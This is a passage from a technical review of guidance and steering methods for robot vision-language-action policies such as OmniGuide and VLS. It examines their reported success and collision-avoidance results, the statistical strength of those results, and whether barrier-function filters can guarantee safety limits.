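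The direct evidence comes from a real two-armed robot plugging in a phone charger. Frozen π0.5 succeeded in 55% of 60 trials, and RetraQ raised this to 76.7% with one critic and 73.3% with another. The first gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), and the second is borderline (p = 0.06). The best competing guidance method reached 63.3% with the first critic and 66.7% with the second, but 60 trials are too few to distinguish these results from RetraQ's. Another competing method, which also follows the critic's gradient without a filter, fell to 0% with the first critic.

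Each critic needed 270 robot attempts, which the program collected by returning the robot to a critical moment, varying the next chunk, and letting the frozen policy finish the task. When Liu and colleagues also let the policy's weights change, success reached 98.3% after 30 minutes of practice and 100% after an hour. Anyone who has already set up the robot to practice may therefore prefer to train the policy.

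The filter also weakens when actions have more dimensions. In test problems with up to 32 dimensions, it removed more than 90% of the unwanted part of the gradient at most settings. With 512 dimensions and the same amount of training, it removed at most 16%.

### Keeping the noise consistent with the action

Clémente, Brunswic and their colleagues at Huawei look for the cause of the drift in the noise. Any noisy chunk A is a blend of a clean estimate Ã and an estimate N of the noise it started from:

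A = (1 − τ)N + τÃ

Ordinary guidance shifts the clean estimate Ã by some amount G but leaves the noisy chunk A unchanged. Because A = τÃ + (1 − τ)N, the implied noise N must shift by −τG/(1 − τ). At τ = 0.9, N moves nine times as far as Ã, in the opposite direction. The update then behaves as if the chunk had started from noise that the policy would hardly ever draw.

*Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching* (Clémente, Brunswic and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the shift in N explicitly as a remedy. The program either leaves N unchanged or moves it in the same direction as G, then blends the two estimates again for the next step. This requires no extra runs of the network.

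In simulation, a small policy picked up a cube in 99.8% of trials when no obstacle was in its way. With an obstacle, its success rate over 256 layouts was 21% without guidance, 36% with ordinary guidance, 77% when N stayed fixed, and 81% when N moved with the action. The difference between the last two is too small to tell which is better.

Some of this gain may come from stronger guidance, because the reported comparison used the same nominal strength for all three methods. At τ = 0.5 with a step of 0.1, the same G moves the chunk by 0.2G under ordinary guidance, 0.6G if N is held fixed, and 1.0G if N moves too. OmniGuide may also have less to gain than ordinary guidance did here, because it keeps the derivative through the network, which this version of ordinary guidance left out.

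A second experiment better addresses guidance strength. On four simulated tasks with a robotic hand, a planner supplied some of the numbers describing the movement and the policy filled in the rest. Clémente and colleagues tried ordinary guidance at many strengths, and its performance fell sharply when the planner supplied 20% of the numbers or fewer. Coupled guidance kept nearly its full performance down to about 5%, without tuning. They also tested the method on image restoration, but not on a real robot or a VLA.

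### Pushing less near the end

If late pushes do the most damage, an engineer could simply weaken them. Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, give a theoretical reason to do so. They ask when adding a push g leaves the policy's distribution p of noisy samples unchanged, and find the condition

∇ · g + g · ∇ log p = 0

The first term measures whether the push spreads neighboring samples apart or squeezes them together. The second measures whether it moves samples toward more or less probable regions. A push that satisfied the condition exactly would leave the distribution unchanged and couldn't steer anything, so the aim is only to limit the two terms.

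The method reduces the part of the guidance that points along ∇ log p. It also multiplies the rest by (1 − τ)⁴, with a set minimum for this multiplier, because the first term tends to rise steeply near the end of denoising. Halfway through denoising, the multiplier is about 6%.

Esmati and colleagues tested this only on image generation, where the push came from comparing the model's output with and without a prompt. On one image model, shrinking the part of the push along ∇ log p reduced the distance from real images, by a standard measure, from 32.6 to 31.4, and adding the schedule reduced it to 29.3. The schedule is the opposite of OmniGuide's, whose constant λ concentrates the push in the later steps. No robot experiment has tested this schedule, but it fits the earlier block-stacking result, in which guidance worked far better when it stopped before the later steps.

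### Returning the robot to familiar situations

An ordinary action chunk can still leave the arm somewhere that no demonstration covered, so the policy has to choose its next chunk from an unfamiliar view. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, use guidance to bring the robot back to states seen in the demonstrations.

Their program compares the current camera image with every image in the demonstrations, using features from the policy's own vision network. If the nearest match is close enough, the policy acts without guidance. Otherwise, a dynamics model predicts the features of the scene after a proposed chunk of actions, and the gradient adjusts those actions to bring the predicted features closer to those of a demonstration. The method is named after barrier functions in control theory, but it only penalizes distance from the demonstrations and doesn't enforce a limit on it.

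This guidance acts only near the end of denoising, for example in the last 10 of 100 steps, because the dynamics model is unreliable on very noisy actions. The case for early guidance applies less here because this guidance pushes actions toward the training data, so a late push is less likely to drive them away from it.

In simulation, with a fifth of the usual demonstrations, the method raised success from 27% to 39% at hanging a tool and from 68% to 85% at a two-arm hammer handover. On a real arm threading a belt around two pulleys, success rose from 55% to 75%, with 40 trials each, a difference of about two standard errors. Sun and Song also tried a publicly available policy for placing a cup on a saucer. When the robot's camera started out facing away from both objects, the policy alone kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. With guidance, the arm tilted the camera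 back toward the table and finished the task. From ordinary starting positions, the policy did equally well with and without guidance.

These were small policies trained for particular tasks. Sun and Song's method needs the original demonstrations and a separate dynamics model for each task. The dynamics model for the belt task took 400 additional robot attempts. Someone who downloads a VLA may not have its training data, and the method can't measure familiarity without that data.

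### When the familiar action is the unsafe one

Pulling actions toward the training data can work against obstacle avoidance. If every demonstration reaches straight across the table and a glass now stands in the way, the nearest familiar action hits the glass. Both RetraQ's final step and Sun and Song's guidance would move the arm back toward the glass.

Even the exact correction can't solve this, because it only changes how often the policy's existing movements occur. Jiang and colleagues attributed the collisions in their simulated trials mainly to training data that contained too few ways around an obstacle. In other failures, the push interfered with the task, for example by canceling the upward movement when the arm had to lift an object and had found no way around the obstacle. A stronger push might have prevented some of the collisions, but only by forcing movements the policy had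 never learned.

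## Does guidance help robots complete more tasks?

In most published tests, robots completed more tasks with guidance, but the gain varied widely. OmniGuide raised average success by 54 percentage points in its latest headline result, and VLS raised it by 13 points in a simulated test on altered tasks. The robots, tasks and starting policies differed, so this gap doesn't show which method is better. To interpret either number, we need to know how many trials were run, what counted as success, and whether the policy could already do the task.

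### Simulated kitchens

Song and colleagues ran GR00T N1.6 in RoboCasa with 50 trials per setting. They used the sink task, a pick-and-place task with added clutter, and Multi-Choice, in which the robot had to handle one named object among several placed at random.

A pull toward the target raised success on Multi-Choice, where choosing the right object is most of the task. Collision guidance mainly kept the arm from hitting furniture, and Song and colleagues call its effect on success slight. Their test of OmniGuide's two stages found a 26-point gain in success, which is large enough that the test may have included Multi-Choice. In a cluttered version of Multi-Choice, the pull improved success, collision guidance improved safety, and combining them improved both.

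Song and colleagues found that the collision field worked across a wide range of strengths. Beyond that range, the robot completed fewer tasks because the field interfered with movements the tasks required.

These gains also relied on the simulator's exact depth and object positions. On a real robot, an error in the target's position could pull the gripper to the wrong place and reduce the gains.

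### Bowls, bins and an oven

The real-robot tests used π0.5 on a seven-joint Franka arm. VGGT supplied the geometry and Gemini chose the targets, so the results include the errors those models made.

Three tasks tested semantic grounding, the ability to connect an instruction to the right thing in the scene. The robot had to put an object in the bowl closer to a picture of a named celebrity, pick up the requested object from among five, or put a soda can in the recycling bin instead of the compost bin. Three more tasks tested imitation. The robot had to open a drawer, a cabinet or a miniature oven, guided by one video of a person. The remaining three tasks tested collision avoidance.

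Song and colleagues compared OmniGuide with F3RM on grounding. F3RM is a 2023 method that attaches CLIP's image features to a 3D model of the scene and looks for the best match to the instruction. With F3RM, the robot first scans the scene with a camera in its gripper, and it needs a few human demonstrations to learn how to grasp and place things. OmniGuide did better on all three tasks, which Song and colleagues attribute to CLIP's features being too limited for questions such as where a soda can belongs or which picture shows the celebrity.

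Under that explanation, much of the gain comes from Gemini. The comparison shows that a VLM is better than CLIP at choosing the target, but it provides less evidence about whether guided denoising is a better way to reach it. Giving F3RM the target that Gemini chose would have separated the two effects.

The comparison for imitation is better matched, because both methods used the same hand tracker. DemoDiffusion (2025) uses the person's movement to set the starting noise, then lets the policy denoise without further guidance. It also moves on to the next part of the demonstration whether or not the last part worked. In the cabinet task, its gripper sometimes closed and pulled away without catching the handle, whereas a robot using OmniGuide can try again.

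OmniGuide succeeded more often than DemoDiffusion on all three imitation tasks. Unlike DemoDiffusion, it guides every denoising step and responds to failed attempts, but the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

### What ten trials can establish

The two versions of *OmniGuide* have different headline results:

| | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per real task | 5 | 10 |
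| Success without guidance | 24.2% | 28.7% |
| Success with guidance | 92.4% | 82.4% |
| Gain | 68.2 points | 53.7 points |

The gain fell by more than 14 points when the number of trials doubled. If the November averages include the March trials and give both sets equal weight, the added trials succeeded about 72% of the time with guidance and 33% without it, a gain of 39 points. Early results from small samples often shrink because researchers are more likely to publish when the first few trials go well.

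A confidence interval shows how little a few trials say about a single task. For a success rate p in n trials, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 successes in 10 trials, the center is 0.717 and the half-width is 0.227, so the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Other results give these intervals:

| Result | 95% interval |
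|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

A robot might succeed in 3 of 10 trials without guidance and 8 of 10 with it. Even if guidance made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Results on the soda-can task need even more caution, because a robot that always grasps the can and chooses a bin at random would succeed half the time, and would get 8 or more of 10 right in 5.5% of experiments.

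The pooled results are strong evidence that guidance helped on this set of tasks, though the evidence for any one task is weak. With nine tasks and ten trials each, the standard error of the difference between 28.7% and 82.4% is about 6 points, so chance can't explain a gain of 54 points. Song and colleagues chose difficult tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The headline averages are hard to reconstruct. Nine tasks with five trials each make 45 trials, but 24.2% and 92.4% of 45 are 10.9 and 41.6, which aren't whole numbers of successes. The November averages don't fit 90 trials either. They may include simulated trials or weight the tasks unequally.

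### VLS on altered tasks

Liu and colleagues ran far more trials, all in simulation, on two kinds of change from LIBERO-PRO. Position changes move the objects but keep the instruction. Task changes keep the familiar scene but ask for something else. Each figure below covers ten tasks with 20 trials each, for a version of π0.5 that the LeRobot team had fine-tuned on LIBERO:

| Change and group of tasks | π0.5 alone | With VLS | Gain in points |
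|---|---|---|---|
| Task change, Goal | 12.0% | 33.5% | 21.5 |
| Task change, Spatial | 48.5% | 54.0% | 5.5 |
| Task change, Long | 21.5% | 25.5% | 4.0 |
| Task change, Object | 10.5% | 41.0% | 30.5 |
| Position change, Goal | 29.0% | 38.0% | 9.0 |
| Position change, Spatial | 41.0% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
| Position change, Long | 11.0% | 15.5% | 4.5 |
| Position change, Object | 16.0% | 45.0% | 29.0 |
| Overall | 23.69% | 36.81% | 13.12 |

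The overall gain is about eight times its standard error, but the two Object rows account for 57% of it. Without them, the average gain is 7.6 points. The Spatial and Long gains are each small enough to be due to chance.

Differences between the tasks may explain these results. In LIBERO's Object tasks, the robot puts one of several grocery items in a basket, so the movement stays much the same and only the target changes. A score that pulls the gripper toward the right item fixes the main problem. In the Spatial tasks, the instruction identifies one of two identical bowls by its location, so the VLM has to work out which bowl is meant before it can help. The Long tasks have several parts, and failing any one fails the whole task.

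The choice of policy mattered about as much as the guidance. Switching from the original π0.5, which scored 10.75% overall, to LeRobot's version added 12.94 points, compared with 13.12 for VLS. OpenVLA (an earlier VLA) and π0 scored zero on every group. Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that VLS also improved those two models, but their results table includes VLS only with the fine-tuned π0.5. Results for π0 would have been especially useful for showing whether guidance helps a policy that never succeeds by itself.

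### Choosing among behaviors on CALVIN

On CALVIN, the simulated desk with blocks, drawers and switches, Liu and colleagues used VLS to guide a small diffusion policy instead of a VLA. The guided robot succeeded in 94% of trials with movable blocks and 87% of trials with the door, drawer, button and switch. These rates were 7.4 and 9.6 times the unguided policy's, so the unguided policy succeeded in about 13% and 9% of trials.

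Such low starting rates probably mean that the policy often chose the wrong behavior, not that it performed behaviors badly. A policy that chooses at random among eight learned behaviors will perform the requested one 12.5% of the time, however well it performs each. On this reading, VLS mostly steered the policy toward the requested behavior, which is useful but easier than correcting a grasp that fails.

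Liu and colleagues also ran DynaGuide and Wang and colleagues' method on the same policy. Both did better overall than no guidance, though Wang and colleagues' method failed with the movable blocks, whose positions changed between trials. The abstract gives VLS's improvement on CALVIN as 31%, while a figure caption gives its lead over the other methods as 15 to 25 points. The introduction gives the improvement as "up to" 31%, so this may be the largest gap on a single task, and the caption may give averages.

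In an ablation, the researchers removed one part of VLS at a time to test which parts produced the gains. Without the gradient, success fell almost to zero and attempts took much longer. Removing the resampling or the repulsion between chunks affected success much less, but made the robot slower and less consistent. Larger batches of chunks improved success but took more time to compute.

This seems to conflict with the PreferenceFlow tests, in which choosing the best of five complete chunks worked as well as following the gradient. The starting policies explain much of the difference. π0.5 already succeeded at 69% of the connector insertions, so one of five chunks was likely to be good, while the CALVIN policy rarely attempted the requested action. VLS also carries out the first chunk in the batch after resampling, even if another has a higher score. The ablation therefore shows that VLS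 depends on its gradient, but a method that ranks many finished chunks might still work.

### Half a point for a grasp

Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real Franka arm, which had to put an orange on a red or green plate. A harder version also required choosing between an orange and a banana. VLS averaged 69% on these familiar tasks, 19 points above the policy alone. They then replaced a plate with a yellow one, swapped the plates' positions, or replaced the banana with a previously unseen mug. VLS outperformed the policy alone under all three changes, raising the score from 0 to 40% with the mug.

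These percentages include partial credit, so they aren't completion rates. In each set of 20 trials, grasping the correct object earned half a point and finishing the task earned a full point. A robot that always picked up the orange and put it on the wrong plate would score 50%, the same as the unguided policy's average. The 69% could mean that the robot finished 69% of the trials and grasped nothing correctly in the rest, or that it finished only 38% and grasped the correct object in all the others. The 40% with the mug could be 8 completed trials or 16 correct grasps with no correct placement.

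Giving partial credit can substantially increase the measured benefit of guidance. Gökmen and colleagues, whose method steers π0.5 with learned offsets, reported results on a real arm both with and without half credit for partial completion. Without it, steering raised the score from 28% to 67%, a gain of 39 points. With it, the score rose from 32% to 79%, a gain of 47 points.

The unguided robot never grasped the mug in 20 trials. That zero is more informative than the 40% because it means guidance had some effect, even if the robot finished few of the tasks.

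### Did the policy already have the skill?

Liu and colleagues argue that these policies have the necessary motor skills but fail to use them in new layouts. Song and colleagues argue that guidance adds knowledge the policy lacks. Both can be right in the celebrity task, since Gemini recognizes the face and π0.5 can already put an object in a bowl. The oven task is harder to interpret because the human video supplies the hand's path as well as the target. If π0.5 had never learned to open anything like an oven door, success there would be evidence against the view that guidance only helps a policy use skills it already has. To settle this, we would need to know whether the unguided policy can open the oven in another position.

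Gökmen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a policy can have a skill it doesn't use without steering. In the scene where π0.5 picked up the wrong object from all 32 random starts, it picked up the requested pack of butter from 26 of them with their steering. The steering only affects where the gripper goes and leaves the grasp to the policy, so π0.5 must already have been able to grasp the butter.

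They reproduced the same kind of failure in a simple two-dimensional world. They trained a small policy on demonstrations that always went to the nearer of two objects, then tried to steer it to the farther one. Choosing the best of 1,024 random starts succeeded in 3% of cases, while optimizing their learned offsets for two steps succeeded in 88%. The policy had learned to reach those locations in other training scenes, so it was capable of the movement but rarely produced it here.

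Results were less encouraging on harder tasks. The steered robot still failed in nearly four of every five trials on Gökmen and colleagues' 62 difficult LIBERO tasks, even with exact target positions.

*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where π0.5 almost never succeeds. Its method changes the starting noise, so it isn't a guidance field. A VLM outputs a rough direction for the gripper, and the program turns this into a crude movement. It then runs denoising backward to find noise that matches the movement, and forward again to refine the movement.

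The policy alone succeeded at most once in 50 attempts on each of 42 simulated tasks. Steering raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of them. Generating several action chunks and keeping the one closest to the VLM's direction did so on only 3. On a separate set of ten difficult tasks, steering averaged 8% success.

A further experiment suggests that π0.5 may have the skills for the other tasks. Tang and colleagues kept π0.5 frozen and used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose the starting noise on the ten difficult tasks. Success reached about 30%, and went considerably higher when training began with a single successful steered attempt. The frozen policy could therefore do more than steering had revealed. When guidance fails, the policy may lack the skill, or the guidance may not have brought it out.

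### What "already has" can mean

Two papers seem to disagree about whether steering can go beyond what a policy has learned. Gökmen and colleagues prove that any set of action chunks with zero probability under the original policy still has zero probability after steering. They conclude that steering can only reuse motions the policy already has. *RL²-VLA* (2026) describes gradient-based steering as able to move a policy beyond its original distribution of actions, but heavily dependent on the external model that supplies the guidance.

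The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Denoising starts from Gaussian noise, which has nonzero probability density at every value. The proof assumes a smooth, invertible flow, so every finished action chunk also has nonzero density, even a useless one, though that density may be extremely small. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't separate learned movements from unlearned ones, because both have nonzero density.

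Gökmen and colleagues computed the probability density of 48 chunks from π0.5 with and without steering. Steering typically changed the density by a factor of about e¹⁶⁷⁵, so in practice π0.5 would never have generated the steered chunks in that scene without steering.

So it is more useful to say that a policy "already has" a skill when it makes the movement reliably in other scenes, not just when it might produce the right chunk if we wait long enough. The butter grasp and the two-dimensional test fit this meaning well. DynaGuide also tested a policy without such a skill. The robot touched a computer mouse twice as often, but its policy had never learned to handle one.

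### When the policy was already right

Guidance can also reduce success. Two of LIBERO-PRO's other changes alter the objects' appearance or the wording of the instruction but leave the goal the same. π0.5 handled these well by itself, and steering made it worse, even though the targets were correct:

| Change | π0.5 alone | With Gökmen and colleagues' steering |
|---|---|---|
| Objects' appearance | 86.5% | 73.2% |
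| Wording | 96.4% | 84.1% |
| Objects' positions | 26.6% | 45.6% |
| Goal | 26.0% | 52.1% |

Each figure covers 800 trials, so chance doesn't explain the losses. Most of the other steering methods that Gökmen and colleagues tested on π0.5 also lowered success when only the objects' appearance changed. Leaving guidance on all the time may therefore raise success on unfamiliar tasks but lower it on familiar ones. Tests that include only tasks the policy struggles with, as most of OmniGuide's do, can't detect this drop.

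The success rates above for OmniGuide and VLS come from the teams that built those methods. *VG-Steer* (2026) cites both, and Gökmen and colleagues discuss both but chose four other methods for their comparisons. Liu and colleagues did independently test DynaGuide on CALVIN, where it again improved on the unguided policy.

Comparing results across papers is risky even when the benchmark has the same name. On LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, π0.5 alone scored about 21% in Liu and colleagues' tests, 24% with LeRobot's fine-tuning, 27% in Gökmen and colleagues' tests, and 54% to 56% on Xu and colleagues' two groups of tasks. The range of these baseline scores is larger than the average gain from VLS.

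## Does guidance reduce collisions, and at what cost?

In OmniGuide's tests, guidance greatly reduced collisions but didn't make them rare. In the simulated kitchens, a trial counts as unsafe if any part of the robot's body touches static furniture even once. Song and colleagues report that, on average, guidance raised the safety rate, the share of trials with no recorded collision, from 7.0% to 81.0%. At those rates, a robot doing 20 tasks would hit something during about 19 of them without guidance and about 4 with it.

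RoboCasa's success rate ignores these contacts, so the two rates have to be read together.

The 81.0% safety rate comes from the November version of the paper. In the March version it was 93.5%, with the same unguided rate of 7.0%. The November version has twice as many real-robot trials, which may explain part of the drop, though oddly the unguided average didn't change. The project's web page, *OmniGuide Universal Guidance Fields for Enhancing Generalist Robot Policies*, lists success as 68.2% and safety as 86.5%, but those are the March gains in percentage points, not the rates.

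### Protecting more of the arm

Two simulated tests with the sink spout show what the robot gives up for safety. In one, the researchers varied the number of probe points, the points on the robot that the field can push. In the other, they added random errors to the depth measurements. The last column below isn't in their results. It gives the possible range for the share of trials in which the robot turned the spout without hitting anything:

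| Setting | Success | Safety | Both in the same trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe points | 76% | 8% | 0 to 8% |
| One point, on the gripper | 84% | 14% | 0 to 14% |
| Five points | 66% | 62% | 28% to 62% |
| No depth noise | 72% | 48% | 20% to 48% |
| Most depth noise | 48% | 74% | 22% to 48% |

With one point on the gripper, the robot turned the spout more often than in any other setting but still hit something in 86% of trials. With 50 trials per setting, neither rate clearly differs from the rate without guidance. Using five points raised safety by 54 percentage points over no guidance, far more than chance could explain. Five points probably helped more because many collisions involved parts of the robot that a single gripper point doesn't protect. But if the program adds up the energies of all the points, guidance is also stronger with five than with one, which may account for part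 of the gain.

Whether guidance lowers the success rate is less certain. The rate was 10 percentage points lower with five probe points than with none, a difference of only about one standard error. The drop from 84% with one probe point to 66% with five is about two standard errors.

Even if the loss is real, the trade was a good one. Without guidance, the robot turned the spout without a collision in at most 8% of trials. With five points, it did so in at least 28%, because rates of 66% and 62% must overlap by that much. Collision-free completions therefore more than tripled. The overlap also shows that touching the spout doesn't count as a collision, since the robot can't turn it any other way.

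Reporting the joint rate directly would remove the guesswork. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports it as SafeSuccess. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, sorts every trial into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure.

With five points, 38% of trials still had a collision. Some of those collisions may have involved the elbow, which the field can't control directly through GR00T N1.6's gripper displacements.

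### Why noisy depth raised the safety rate

A robot with worse depth measurements can hit fewer things because random errors make obstacles look bigger. The errors scatter the measured points in front of and behind the true surface, and the field uses the distance to the nearest occupied cell. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm and a patch of cupboard contributes 1,000 points. The point measured closest to the robot will typically be about 3 cm in front of the cupboard. The field then pushes a gripper 8 cm from the real surface as if it were 5 cm away, with a strength of 20 instead of 12.5.

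The larger obstacles also block movements that the task needs. Success fell by 24 points and safety rose by 26, both more than two standard errors. The robot avoided roughly one collision for each success lost, compared with about five when going from no probe points to five. The possible range for clean completions hardly changed, so there is no sign that the extra caution produced more of them. In at least 26% of trials with the most noise, the robot touched no furniture but failed to turn the spout.

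These results don't show that guidance is safe with poor perception. Random scatter is a mild error because some points almost always land on the robot's side of the surface. If the reconstruction gets the scale of the room wrong, a whole shelf can appear farther from the robot than it is, and if it misses a glass door, guidance won't push the arm away from the door.

### Turning up the strength

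Engineers can also make the robot more cautious by raising λ, the guidance strength. Song and colleagues tested this on a simulated pick-and-place task. They turned off the choice of starting noise so that only the gradient affected the result. Safety improved as λ rose, but the task success rate fell when λ was very high.

When a task ends near furniture, the field resists the movement most just as the robot is about to finish. To put a cup down 5 cm from a wall, for example, the gripper has to go where the push is 20, three times as strong as at the edge of the field's 15 cm range. A lower λ lets the gripper in but also weakens the protection everywhere else.

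A wide range of λ works, but someone still has to set the value by hand, and the right choice depends on how bad a collision is compared with a failed task. A robot putting away plastic tubs can use a lower λ than one working beside a glass cabinet.

Combining fields makes their weights harder to choose, because giving one too much weight can defeat its own purpose as well as the other's. Overshoot is one possible reason a stronger push away from obstacles could cause more collisions. Suppose a probe point is in a 10 cm gap, 1 cm from the left side, and a denoising step moves it 4 cm, to the middle of the gap. At 2.5 times the strength, the same step moves it 10 cm, which puts it 1 cm inside the right side. Later steps may correct this, unless it happens on the last step. Clipping the gradient reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

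In the same simulator, guiding the robot along a path from a motion planner improved both safety and success. The path shows the policy a way around the places it should avoid, whereas a repulsive field only keeps the arm away from them and leaves the policy to find its own route. However, the planner needs an accurate map.

### Barriers and people in front of a real arm

Song and colleagues ran three collision tests with π0.5 on the real Franka arm, which had to avoid a fixed barrier, an obstacle that appeared suddenly, and a person who got in its way. OmniGuide did better on all three than both the policy alone and a program that optimizes the policy's finished trajectory to avoid collisions. According to the researchers, that program performed poorly when the policy's original trajectory was very unsafe, whereas guidance could change the trajectory while the policy was still generating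 it.

These tests include errors from a real 3D reconstruction, which the simulated kitchens don't. But each test had only ten trials, so the results are better evidence that the method works outside a simulator than of its collision rate.

The test with a person is also the closest these experiments come to showing whether guidance is safe around people. It shows that the arm can respond to someone blocking its way, but it doesn't measure how hard the arm would hit a person it failed to avoid. The field doesn't distinguish people from objects, so a forearm and a shelf at the same distance produce the same push. The filter that removes task-relevant objects could increase the risk. If someone says "put the cup in my hand", the points that best match the instruction may include the hand, and the program would stop treating it as an obstacle.

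### Guided policies on safety benchmarks

Shared benchmarks would make these results easier to compare with those of other methods. One candidate is VLA-Arena, which has 170 simulated tasks. Five groups of these tasks test safety, and in them a penalty builds up as the robot breaks constraints. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that leading VLAs did not adequately account for those constraints. Song and colleagues cite VLA-Arena but ran their simulated tests in RoboCasa.

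*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) tests a related method on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that adds obstacles to LIBERO's tabletop tasks. Some obstacles stand near the target and others in the arm's path. The method corrects π0.5 during denoising by finding the smallest change to the action chunk, rather than adding a push, that keeps the predicted gripper outside a margin around each obstacle.

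With guidance, the robot avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed the task in 81.6%. With AEGIS, a filter that corrects one finished action at a time, the figures were 77.9% and 68.1%. Guidance improved the two rates by 4.9 and 13.5 percentage points. The abstract's figures of 6.3% and 19.8% are relative improvements. Task completion improved more than collision avoidance, with the largest gains on long tasks. This suggests that changing the plan early disrupts the task less than making a large correction at the last moment.

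The 82.8% isn't comparable with OmniGuide's 81.0%. SafeLIBERO detects collisions from where objects end up, so brushing against an obstacle without moving it wouldn't count. English and colleagues also took the obstacles' positions from the simulator and modeled only the gripper.

Retraining can also reduce unsafe behavior, with little loss of success. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 607 pairs of its own successful attempts. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe attempt from the same starting point. On new starting positions in LIBERO's Spatial tasks, safety rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Retraining is a good option for hazards that recur, but the policy would still have to handle, without guidance, any obstacle unlike those in the training attempts.

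### What a collision rate leaves out

A measure that counts any contact does not distinguish a light brush against a cupboard from a blow that dents it. Fan and colleagues include an OmniGuide-style measure with a threshold of 0.5 newtons, but leave it out of their safety score because nearly every trial in contact-heavy scenes exceeds that threshold. Their main limit is 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20 kg object. They took it from a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, as a stand-in for use in simulation.

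The safety rate depends heavily on the force limit. On RoboCasa-365, a larger version of the kitchen simulator, nine unguided policies had an average safety rate of 49% with the 200-newton limit, 26% with 100 newtons, and 77% with 500. OmniGuide's safety rate can't show whether the remaining collisions were gentler or harder than without guidance.

It also covers only contact between the robot and static furniture, so it leaves out knocking over a glass or hitting a cupboard with a pan the robot is holding. Such accidents are common. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, π0.5 pushed an object it should have left alone by more than 5 mm in 23.5% of episodes, but exceeded the force limit in only 1%. In the kitchens, policies tilted what they were carrying by more than 15 degrees in 47% of the episodes in which a spill was a concern. Keeping the arm away from shelves doesn't prevent tilting, but engineers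 could add an energy for tilt, since the gripper's predicted orientation largely determines it.

The task itself may make some contact unavoidable. In Fan and colleagues' tests, every policy broke at least one limit each time it successfully moved an object from a drawer to the counter. Either the task needs a different movement or the limit is wrong for it, and raising λ wouldn't show which.

A robot can also score well on safety by doing very little. Fan and colleagues checked for this by counting safe failures in which the robot never touched anything. These were rare, at most 7.2% for any policy and group of tasks. Guided policies need the same check, because a collision field can make a robot hesitate.

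An action can be dangerous even if the robot collides with nothing, such as putting a metal bowl in a microwave and switching it on. *HazardArena* (2026) tests for this with pairs of similar scenes, one safe and one unsafe. One defense it examines uses a VLM to check actions before the robot carries them out, but this check misses hazards the VLM doesn't recognize. Telling a policy to be careful may not help much either. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) found that safety prompts and other outside guidance brought only limited gains for VLAs that steer mobile robots. The VLM inside the policy still had some relevant safety knowledge, but the robot's movements didn't reliably reflect it.

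Finally, these tests are far too small to measure rare accidents. Suppose a guided robot completed 50 trials without a collision. If its true collision rate were p, the chance of that record would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A perfect score would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 6%. A robot doing 20 tasks a day could still average more than one collision daily. For ten perfect trials on the real arm, the limit is 26%. Showing that fewer than one task in 1,000 ends in a collision would take about 3,000 consecutive trials without a collision, in conditions like those the robot will face. If none of those trials included a child reaching across the counter, we would still learn little about that risk.

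## Can guidance guarantee that a limit is never crossed?

Soft guidance can't guarantee that a robot never crosses a limit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that OmniGuide offers "no strict success guarantee" because it only shapes the policy's distribution of actions.

Guidance can't guarantee that a limit is never crossed, because its push is capped. The guided velocity is v − λ · clip(∇L, α), so the push is at most λα, and a large enough policy velocity v always outweighs it. With λ = 0.01 and α = 20, the push can't exceed 0.2. If the policy's velocity toward a shelf is 0.5, the plan keeps moving toward the shelf at 0.3 or more, however close it gets.

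Even without the cap, the push couldn't guarantee that a limit is never crossed. A very strong push can overshoot, and even a perfect sampler would allow close passes. OmniGuide's collision energy L is −log D, where D is the distance to the nearest surface, so guidance multiplies the policy's probability for each position by exp(−L), which is proportional to D. A position 1 cm from a shelf therefore gets a fifth of the weight of one 5 cm away. If the policy is ten times as likely to choose the closer position, the guided robot still chooses it twice as often as the farther one.

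### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For collisions, h can be the clearance between the robot and the nearest obstacle. At each step, the robot must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

where γ is the largest share of the remaining clearance that the robot may use up in one step. With 5 cm of clearance and γ = 0.2, at least 4 cm must remain. If the policy commands a 3 cm approach, the program cuts it to 1 cm. From 4 cm the robot may approach by another 0.8 cm, then by 0.64 cm. After ten steps at the maximum rate, 0.54 cm is left. The clearance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, no matter how strongly the policy favors moving closer.

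A safety filter usually looks for the permitted action u that is closest to the policy's own:

minimize |u − u_policy|² subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

If h changes linearly with the action, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond. Suppose the policy commands the robot to move 3 cm toward a flat shelf and 2 cm along it. With the numbers above, the filter reduces the movement toward the shelf to 1 cm and leaves the movement along it unchanged. If an action already obeys the rule, the filter doesn't change it.

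The continuous version, dh/dt ≥ −kh, limits the speed of approach to k times the clearance h. With k = 10 per second, a gripper 5 cm from an obstacle may approach at up to 0.5 m/s.

The rule doesn't depend on where the action came from. An engineer can apply it to the finished action, to the chunk at every denoising step, or to a complete draft of the path.

### Correcting the finished action

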